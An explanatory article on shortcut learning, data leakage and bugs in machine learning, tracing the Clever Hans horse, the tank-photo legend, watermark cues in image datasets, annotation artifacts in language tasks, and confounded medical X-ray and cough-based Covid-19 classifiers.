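# Shortcut learning, data leakage and bugs behind remarkable machine learning results

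## What counts as a mundane explanation?

Machine learning programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote down. Sometimes such a program does something that informed people did not expect and that seems to call for explanation, such as scoring far higher than the task should allow or showing an odd habit that nobody meant to teach it. The surprise may reveal a new ability, or it may be an artefact, meaning that the data, the test or the code produced the result rather than the supposed ability. A mundane explanation accounts for a surprise using only known causes, such as a misleading cue in the data, test answers that reached the program before the test, a programming error, a badly specified reward or chance.

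### Clever Hans

In 1904, visitors to a Berlin courtyard could ask questions in German to Hans, a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also gave the factors of 28, worked out dates, named musical notes and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. Ordinary fraud was hard to believe because von Osten charged nothing and Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, looked for signals to Hans and found none.

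The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive tests in October and November 1904, under Carl Stumpf of Berlin's Psychological Institute. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English edition of his 1907 book, describes two changes to the usual show. First, Pfungst made sure the questioner did not know the answer. He held up numerals so that only the horse could see them. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Pfungst mixed these trials with ordinary ones, so that a tired or sulky horse could not account for the difference in results. Second, he put large blinders on Hans to hide the questioner.

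| Condition | Trials | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals, questioner knew the answer | 42 | 98% |
| Numerals, questioner did not know | 49 | 8% |
| Sums, questioner knew the answer | 31 | 94% |
| Sums, questioner did not know | 31 | 10% |
| Blinders on, Hans could see the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Blinders on, Hans could not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |

So Hans needed to see someone who knew the answer. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that they leaned forward a little after asking a question, to watch the hoof, which was Hans's cue to start tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's tension eased and their head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped.

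The case is strong because Pfungst also ran the test in reverse. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results. It is hard to see why a horse that could add would give such answers, even if von Osten was right that Hans failed with questioners who didn't know the answer because he noticed their ignorance and lost respect for them. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part himself, tapping with his hand while people thought of a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the same involuntary movements, and few noticed any movement.

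Von Osten's first pair of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of those trials right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse did not need his eyes. A leaky control can be worse than none, because people stop looking once they have it. Animal researchers learned this lesson first, but Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many animal studies still got through peer review without proper controls for cueing.

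### What a test score supports

Suppose a plant nursery wants a program that can detect from a photograph of a leaf whether the plant is diseased. Staff collect 1,000 photographs, and an expert labels each one "diseased" or "healthy". The staff set aside 200 at random as the held-out test set. The program, called a model, guesses the labels of the other 800, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make wrong guesses rarer. The test set is needed because a model could do well on the 800 simply by memorising them.

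Accuracy, the share of test photographs the model gets right, can make a poor model look good. If only 10 of the 200 leaves are diseased, a model that labels every leaf healthy is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is based on a number the model gives each leaf for how likely it is to be diseased. The AUC is the probability that a random diseased leaf gets a higher number than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. For example, three diseased and four healthy leaves make twelve pairs. If the diseased leaf has the higher number in nine of them, the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. A model that always answers "healthy" also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

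Neither figure shows how the model gets its results. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out in the same way. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the position of the objects instead of their shape.

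At least three rules would have passed the original test: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More test pictures from the same source could not have told these rules apart. The usual random split guarantees that the test pictures come from the same source, so a high score supports the claim "this model does well on pictures like these". The nursery wants to claim that its model recognises disease in leaves generally, which needs a test that separates disease from everything that happened to accompany it in the photographs. Pfungst's two changes separated arithmetic from head movements in the same way.

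### Cues, confounders, leaks and bugs

Suppose the staff photographed sick leaves in blue trays and healthy leaves in white ones. Blue is then a *spurious cue*, a feature that goes with the right answer in this data but has no stable connection with it. If the model learns "blue means diseased", it has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the usual test but fails when somebody puts a sick leaf in a white tray. Spurious cues are in the data whether or not a given model learns to use them.

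Steinmann and colleagues define spurious correlations formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). They call the input features that solve the task in the intended way F_relevant. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, even if it is perfect. Some of these correlations come from the world (waterbirds do tend to appear in front of water) and some only from how people gathered the data (one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures). Steinmann and colleagues accept that nothing in the data determines which features belong in F_relevant. Whether a model took a shortcut therefore depends on what somebody claimed it was doing. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the beak would be spurious.

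A *confounder* is a variable linked to both the input and the label. Suppose the photographs came from two greenhouses, one damp and full of mildew, the other dry, and the camera in the damp one tinted everything yellow. The greenhouse affects both the picture and the chance of disease, so a model can use the tint to predict which leaves are probably diseased without detecting any spots on them.

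*Leakage* happens when a model gets information during development or testing that it would not have in the use the claim is about. The staff took five near-identical pictures of every leaf and then split the pictures at random, so most leaves in the test set also appeared in the training set. The model can recognise those leaves and recall their labels, which it can't do for a customer's leaf that it was never trained on. A *bug* is an error in the code, and it can be much cruder. The nursery's scoring script compares the expert's labels with themselves instead of with the model's answers, so it reports 100%.

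Researchers use the term "Clever Hans predictor" for a model that gives right answers by means of a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes such models as common in safety-critical medical tasks. Models that look for patterns in unlabelled data can also rely on shortcuts. According to heise's *Smart Hans effect*, a team led by TU Berlin found models of this kind sorting lung X-rays partly by the notes at the edge of the image instead of by signs of Covid-19.

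### Four outcomes

People who check a surprising result must answer three separate questions: whether the result was real, whether the model worked as claimed, and whether the cause was ordinary. The answers combine into four outcomes.

- (a) The score or effect was not real. Correct the scoring script, or keep all pictures of one leaf on the same side of the split, and it shrinks or vanishes.
- (b) The score was real, but the model used another rule than the one claimed. The blue trays belong here, and so does Hans, who really did give right answers day after day.
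- (c) The behaviour was real and its cause ordinary. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, lists a robot footballer whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it. The robot truly did this, and the reward explains why.
- (d) The effect was real and no artefact explains it.

It can be hard to tell (a) from (b), since both end with a weaker claim. A practical test is to collect new cases in exactly the same way as the old ones. The nursery's score stays the same on new leaves in the same coloured trays, so that case is (b). The other case is (a), because its score falls on new leaves that have no twins in the training set. Bugs can belong to more than one category. An error in the scoring code gives (a), but an error in the program that delivers a model's answers to its users can give (c), because the users really do receive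 the strange text. Mixed cases are also fairly common. For example, a model may owe half its success to the trays and half to the spots.

Outcome (d) is only as reliable as the search behind it. In September 1904, thirteen men concluded that the case of the horse Hans differed in principle from any known one. They had ruled out deliberate tricks and the kinds of unintentional signal they knew about, but Stumpf, one of the thirteen, later stressed that they had not ruled out unfamiliar kinds. Many newspaper readers took the statement to mean that Hans could think, but an ordinary explanation was found within three months.

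A mundane explanation identifies the cause of a behaviour, but the behaviour can still do harm. A grower who trusts the blue-tray model will leave mildew to spread. Branwen recalls the Soviet army's anti-tank dogs of the Second World War, which had trained on Soviet tanks and in battle sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel. Similarly, a badly specified reward is easy to identify afterwards as the cause of a model's behaviour, but a more capable model may do more damage by pursuing it.

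### The network that learned the weather

Tanks also appear in a cautionary tale that lecturers and writers have repeated for decades. In the tale, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of woods with tanks and 100 of woods without, trained the network on half of them, and found that it classified the other half correctly. When the Pentagon tested the network on its own pictures, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect the weather instead of the tanks.

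This story fits outcome (b) almost too well, which is a reason to doubt it. Branwen collected versions going back to the early 1990s and found no documented experiment behind any of them. The details also vary. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote in 1992 that the photos with tanks were the sunny ones, while the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the sunny ones showed empty forest. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that the difference lay in how someone had developed two rolls of film. Other versions involve Soviet tanks, plywood tanks or the 1991 Gulf War. Jeff Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that the Dreyfus brothers' article called the story a "legend", but that a book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year repeated it almost word for word without that term.

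The story's most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which someone showed a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not report that anyone had ever confirmed this.

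Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, at Philco-Ford, did build a network for finding tanks in aerial photographs, and published on it in 1964. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Branwen guesses that this may be the work Fredkin heard about, and adds that the team's image processing removed absolute brightness, so their network may not have been able to make the famous mistake. Such a failure may still have occurred somewhere, and classified reports are hard to check. But a story with no named researchers, date or paper should not count as a case, however often people repeat it.

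Branwen quotes a better case from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The alcohol formed different bubbles on different days, and a map of which pixels mattered showed that the surprisingly good classifier relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. Even true stories change as they are retold, though. Researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people could catch the fault, but the story is often told as if the fault had embarrassed them.

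A debunking can be wrong in the same ways as any other claim. Fredkin may have been right about the confounder he proposed, but to find out, someone would have had to darken the bright pictures, brighten the dim ones and run the network again.

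## How does a model learn the wrong cue?

Suppose the nursery buys 1,000 leaf photographs, half of diseased plants and half of healthy ones. Most of the diseased-leaf photographs come from one website that watermarks its pictures, so the watermark appears on 450 of those 500 photographs (90%), compared with 25 of the 500 healthy-leaf photographs (5%). The real sign of disease is faint spotting, which is visible on 350 of the diseased leaves, but 150 of the healthy leaves have specks of dust that look the same.

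### What training rewards

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, written θ, to make the average training loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of photographs, xᵢ is one photograph, yᵢ is its label, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the right label. A photograph adds 0.11 to the sum if that probability is 90%, and 2.30 if it is 10%. The formula does not refer to disease, so any feature that helps to predict the labels lowers the loss, regardless of why it is associated with them.

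A very simple model for this task has one weight for the watermark and one for the spots. It adds up the weights of the features in a picture and turns the total into a probability of disease, p. The model's error is 1 − p for a diseased leaf and −p for a healthy one. Each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the sum of the errors on the pictures that have the feature, divided by the number of pictures in the whole set. At the start p is 0.5 for every picture, so each error is +0.5 or −0.5. The watermark appears on 450 diseased leaves and 25 healthy ones, which gives 0.2125 after the division. The spots appear on 350 diseased leaves and 150 healthy ones, which gives 0.100, so the watermark's weight at first grows about twice as fast.

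The model can learn about spots only from its errors, and these shrink as its weight on the watermark grows. If watermarks and spots occur independently within each class, the gradient on the weight for spots falls to about 0.028 once the model has learned all it can from the watermark.

| Rule | Average loss | Usual test | Marks swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 50:50 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Spots only | 0.611 | 70% | 70% |
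| Watermark only | 0.263 | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Best use of both | 0.240 | 92.5% | 7.5% |

The usual test pictures come from the same source, so the watermark rule gets 925 out of every 1,000 right. If somebody swaps the marks, so that 5% of diseased leaves and 90% of healthy ones carry them, the rule gets only 75 right, which is far worse than guessing. The model in the last row has learned that spots are the true sign of disease, and they make it more confident. But they never outweigh the watermark, so it gives the same answers as the model that ignores them.

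### The horse photographs

For years, a real watermark of this kind was present in Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on this collection. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches from each region of a picture and adds up weighted evidence. The other was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures containing the object above the rest, and is 100 for a perfect ranking. Over all 20 kinds of object, the network was well ahead, by 72.12 to 59.99. On horses the two were almost level, with 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher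 vector classifier.

The researchers made relevance maps to find out what lay behind those scores. Their method starts from the final score for "horse" and works back through the calculation. At every step, it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If three inputs added 6, 3 and 1 to a total of 10, they receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the relevance assigned to that total. Every pixel ends up with a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

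The neural network's large shares fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where a small line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag because they came from the same online collection of horse photographs. The pictures had been in use for almost a decade without anyone reporting the tag.

Relevance maps have faults, so a map like this is only a hint. The stronger evidence came from editing the pictures. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, and the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Pfungst's reversed test with Hans followed the same logic.

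The tag cannot explain the whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures did not have one. To see what else the classifier used, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts the relevance maps of a whole class into groups:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink each map to the same small grid, here 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most like it, and look for groups with many links inside and few between them.
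4. Decide how many groups there are from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. Several values near zero followed by a jump indicate that many separate groups.
5. Have a person look at examples from each group.

For the Fisher vector classifier, this gave four groups of horse pictures. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, the hurdles of a show-jumping course in another, and the tag in the other two, one with upright pictures and one with wide ones. Sorting the photographs themselves did not separate these groups because the tag covers so few pixels.

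SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed not to use one. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty strips by copying the pixels at the picture's edge. For aeroplanes this usually made a smooth band of blue, which the network used as part of its evidence for "aeroplane". The aeroplane scores fell when the researchers filled the strips with random noise instead, and rose when they put plain sky-blue strips on pictures of other things. The team had missed this when inspecting the relevance maps by eye. The network still got most of its evidence from the aeroplanes themselves, so this is one of the mixed cases. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applied the same search to ImageNet and scored each class by how sharply its relevance maps split into groups.

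Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector system used the tag and the network, given the same kind of pictures, did not. The Fisher vector system keeps separate numbers for each region of the picture, which makes "text at the bottom left" very easy to pick up. The network had already learned from ImageNet's zebras and sorrel horses what such animals look like, so the true feature was easy for it to learn. Neither explanation was tested separately, but both fit the arithmetic above, in which the model comes to rely on the cue that reduces errors soonest.

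A model can learn the wrong cue even without labels. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), the TU Berlin team behind the lung X-ray finding, traced such faults to models trained on unlabelled pictures. If written text makes up a large part of the model's summary of an image, every classifier later built on that summary can inherit the problem.

### Do networks favour simple cues?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that the cue a network learns depends on the combination of data, network design, loss and training procedure. For example, a convolutional network detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture, so by design it could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons in their example. They also point out that the usual loss does little to push a network to learn more once a simple predictor works. Their claim that networks learn the easiest solution available is nearly circular unless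 someone can identify the easiest solution beforehand.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if separating the classes with it takes a boundary with fewer straight pieces. In one of the paper's datasets, a single cut separates the classes on the first coordinate, while on the other coordinates the classes alternate in five slabs and need four cuts. Another dataset joins pairs of pictures, with a handwritten 0 above a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck in the other, so either half is enough to identify the class.

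To find out whether a trained network used the simple feature or the complex ones, they shuffled each kind separately across the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature cut accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the complex ones had essentially no effect, so the networks had ignored features that predicted the label perfectly. This happened even when the researchers blurred the simple feature so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy while the complex ones allowed 100%. The bias towards simplicity then lowered accuracy on the unshuffled test data too. Two standard remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately disturbed inputs, could fail to correct this bias.

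These are artificial datasets, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of it for small networks when a single straight cut can separate the classes. They also found that networks trained on real photographs, including waterbirds and landbirds, depended on only a few combinations of the input numbers, which is a weaker result than dependence on a single feature. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features can keep their predictive power when the simple one works only for some subgroups of the data. The network then resembles a decision tree with several levels, using the easy cue where there is one and harder cues elsewhere. The horse classifier, which used tags, hurdles and actual horses, looks more like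 this than like the extreme case.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total cost of a rule is

cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (extra bits per example because the rule predicts imperfectly)

In an invented example, a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.5 extra bits per picture, and a shape rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per picture. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total below 2,250 pictures, and the shape rule needs fewer above that. In practice, Marty and colleagues estimate the number of bits needed to describe a rule from how many examples a network needs to learn it, so a "simple" rule is one that a network learns from few examples.

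Experiments with handwritten digits tested the idea. Networks had to say whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and each picture also had a misleading colour and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. Networks trained on few pictures used the colour, but with more pictures they switched to the shape of the digit. Across many settings, the amount of data at which they switched agreed closely with the theory, with a correlation of 0.976.

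The watermark predicted the label better than the shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use it. Reliance on the shape therefore rose with more data, then fell as networks with still more data learned the watermarks. So more data can remove a simple shortcut and later introduce a complicated one. The theory assumes that rules use entirely separate features, whereas real networks moved from one rule to the other gradually, and nobody knows where the turning points lie for an ordinary photograph collection. Still, the result is evidence against the common hope that a shortcut will go away if the dataset is big enough.

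### Cues in text

Language researchers found the problem in natural language inference, a task that seemed to require understanding. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid workers wrote hypotheses to fit a requested relation. People who need a contradiction quickly tend to write "nobody" or "not", which leaves a cue in the hypothesis.

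Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), hid the premise from a basic text classifier, which still got about 67% right on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI. Guessing gets about a third right on either dataset. Poliak and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), also hid the premise and got about 69% on SNLI. Nobody can judge whether one sentence follows from another without reading both, so these scores measure how much the workers' habits revealed about the answers. They do not prove that a model given both sentences uses only those habits.

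*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy et al., 2019) tested that separately with HANS, a test that includes pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. For example, the premise "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" is paired with the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored about 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but mostly wrong when it did not.

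In one test of argument comprehension, a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two unstated assumptions connects them. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, reported that BERT reached 77% at best, three points below untrained people. They found that words such as "not" occurred more often in the correct assumption. They added a copy of each question with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that every word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's performance dropped to chance, a result Geirhos and colleagues also describe. BERT had answered up to 77% of the original questions correctly without following the arguments.

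### Two audits from 2026

BERT is outdated, but people still train models on datasets with the same weakness. One popular collection of real and fake news has 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 98% on it. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) first used only each article's "subject" field, which was enough for a perfect score because the real and fake articles shared no subject labels.

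Without that field, a simple word-counting classifier had an F1 of 0.9935. (F1 combines the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct with the share of fake articles that the classifier catches, and 1 is perfect.) The classifier could still rely on the word "Reuters", which appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles were also in the training set. When Verma removed the word and the overlap, F1 fell only to 0.9814.

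Verma also deleted the 1,000 most telling words, and F1 was still 0.926. Many of those words belonged to house style, such as "said" and the days of the week in agency copy, or "video" and "featured image" on the websites. Deleting words could not remove the shortcut because it was spread through the whole writing style.

A better test uses data from a different source. Verma tested classifiers trained on this collection on LIAR, a set of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, and all were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words, against 415 for the articles, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure, but it can hardly explain why the classifiers were less accurate than that rule.

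In a milder test, Verma trained on some news subjects and tested on others. A larger neural model, DistilBERT, did worse than word counting, although it had done better on the usual test. Verma relies mainly on average precision here and wrongly treats it as unaffected by the share of fakes. Even a random ranking scores lower when fakes are rarer, and fakes were 46% of the usual test but 12% of this one. DistilBERT still did worse when Verma evened out the share of fakes, with an F1 of 0.689 against 0.943 for word counting. Before the test, DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from its own training subjects, so the usual check did not reveal the problem. The result shows that the worse classifier can score better on a flawed test, though it comes from one small model and may not hold for much larger ones.

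In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals. Their models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, then predicted whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. The facts came from judgments, which judges write after they have decided the case, so a phrase such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result.

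The researchers used a language model to pick 200 such phrases from the 5,000 three-word phrases in their best classifier, then ran three tests. Scores are F1 averaged over the three results, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all, giveaways removed at the test | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the giveaways | 61.62 |
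| Legal experts with the same summaries | about 51 |

Predictions based on the giveaways alone beat the experts, so beating the experts is not evidence of legal skill. But the classifier's score fell by less than a point when it was trained without the giveaways. Watson and colleagues conclude that useful legal signal remains and that old judgments can be used after an audit.

That conclusion depends on the list of phrases, which is not very reliable. Two legal reviewers checked 30 of the phrases and agreed with each other on 73%, while the language model's labels matched one reviewer's on 67% and the other's on 53%. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which a claimant would know before the hearing. Other giveaways may have stayed in. The fake-news score also barely changed when Verma removed the obvious cues, and what remained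 was still a shortcut.

Documents written before the decision would provide a clearer test. According to Watson and colleagues, a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and colleagues used such documents, and performance dropped. The drop is hard to interpret because early documents may also lack facts that the court later relied on. Researchers can rarely get the claim forms for the British tribunals.

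## What happened when remarkable medical and face-reading results were checked?

Medical researchers usually train models on images that hospitals already have, so each image also carries traces of the machine, the ward and the reason for the scan. All of these can correlate with the diagnosis.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In 2017, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues announced CheXNet, a neural network that they said detected pneumonia on chest X-rays as well as radiologists. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the network and trained and tested it on 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai in New York 42,396, and a hospital network in Indiana 3,807. They trained on X-rays from the first two and kept those from Indiana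 for an external test, which uses data collected separately from the training data.

The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on, Mount Sinai and the NIH, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the difference came from how common pneumonia was at the training hospitals, where 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had the label "pneumonia", against 1.2% of the NIH's. This means that a rule can ignore the lungs, rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, and still get a high AUC. Because the rule gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of the share of pneumonia cases that came from Mount Sinai (about 91.5%) and the share of other X-rays that came from the NIH (79.9%), which is 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set. The rule is useless within a single hospital, where the network's AUC was 0.805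 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but in a sample of NIH pictures, any one of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image was enough to identify the hospital. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell ward patients from emergency patients, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the emergency pictures were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only afterwards.

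To test whether a network that can recognise the hospital also uses it to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% in every set and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
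| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the researchers made the hospital a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better at the hospitals it was trained on and worse in Indiana. This is the study's strongest evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause themselves.

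The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Pooling the hospitals made the internal score far too high, but it did not clearly make the network worse, since the network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on either one alone (0.725 and 0.756). The network did detect pneumonia to some extent, but not as well as 0.931 suggested.

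### One source for the sick, another for the healthy

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect the disease on X-rays had few images from patients with it. Many took all their Covid-19 cases from one collection and all their other cases from an older one. The source of an image therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, whereas at Zech's hospitals it was only a strong predictor. Any difference between the collections, such as the lettering or the cropping, was a spurious cue. A common remedy is to train a network to ignore the source, but that can't work when source and diagnosis are the same variable.

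DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built two datasets of this kind. The first joined 112,120 NIH X-rays without Covid-19 to a collection of 408 from journal figures and websites, which supplied the Covid-19 cases. The second joined 96,270 X-rays without the disease to 1,596 with it, and seemed safer because both parts came from one region of Spain. Networks trained on the two datasets got AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from the same dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 when tested on the other one. Since chance gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost roughly half or more of their apparent advantage over chance.

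The gap could have arisen without shortcuts, because journals tend to publish striking cases and a network could learn real signs of severe disease that milder patients elsewhere lack. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish pictures so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 counted as positive. The gap remained, and simpler models showed it too.

They also edited the X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the left/right markers of a Covid-19 X-ray and a healthy one. The network's estimate of the chance of Covid-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the healthy patient. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such an effect. The estimate for the Covid-19 patient dropped but stayed near 99%, so the network was also using other features. Some of those may have been real signs of disease, because a separate image-generating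 network, trained to turn healthy X-rays into Covid-19 ones, altered the lungs as well as the markers.

The external scores may also be too high, because an external test only reveals reliance on cues that change between places. In both datasets, the position of the patient's shoulders differed between sick and healthy people, so a network could learn that cue from one dataset and use it on the other.

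*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) suggests that how people assemble a dataset greatly affects whether it contains shortcuts. In COVIDx, an early public dataset put together by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast helped to separate the sick from the healthy. Three datasets assembled by medical professionals had neither cue, though they may have had others that weren't tested for.

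### Coughs, sentences and symptoms

A smartphone test for Covid-19 would have been very useful in 2020. In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) gathered coughs from 5,320 people through a website and reported an AUC of 0.97. By July 2022, 93 papers had presented evidence for such tests, and 44 of them reported an AUC or F1 above 0.90.

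Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted those papers and then ran a much larger study for the British government. They recorded 67,842 people who had laboratory test results, of whom 23,514 were infected. Each volunteer coughed, breathed out sharply and read aloud "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". The best classifier used recordings of the sentence rather than the coughs, and had an AUC of 0.846 when participants were split randomly into training and test sets.

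The problem came from how participants were recruited. Most volunteers from the national testing service had taken a test because they felt ill. Others came from a random survey, and most of them were uninfected. As a result, the correlation between having symptoms and having Covid-19 was 0.66 among participants. Coppock and colleagues estimated that it would be 0.15 in the general population with 2% infected. A classifier could therefore do well on the participants' recordings by detecting cold symptoms.

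Their remedy was *matching*, an old method from epidemiology:

1. List the measured confounders that might be audible. Here these were age in ten-year bands, gender, and yes-or-no answers on cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom at all. The researchers added the route by which a person had joined.
2. Put people in the same group only if they agree on every item.
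3. Within each group, keep equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. If a group has 40 infected women in their thirties with only a cough and 12 uninfected ones, keep 12 of each.
4. Combine what is left into a new test set, which here had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people.
5. Run the same classifier on it.

In the new set, every combination of age, gender and listed symptoms is equally common among infected and uninfected people. Any rule that uses only those facts must have an AUC of 0.5, so a higher score has to come from something else in the recording.

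The AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.619. The researchers also trained the classifier on 5,198 matched people, to test whether it had missed a true sound of Covid-19 only because symptoms were easier to learn. This raised the AUC only to 0.635. Some of the remaining performance above chance (0.5) may come from unmeasured confounders, such as background noise, but the researchers' tests of this were inconclusive.

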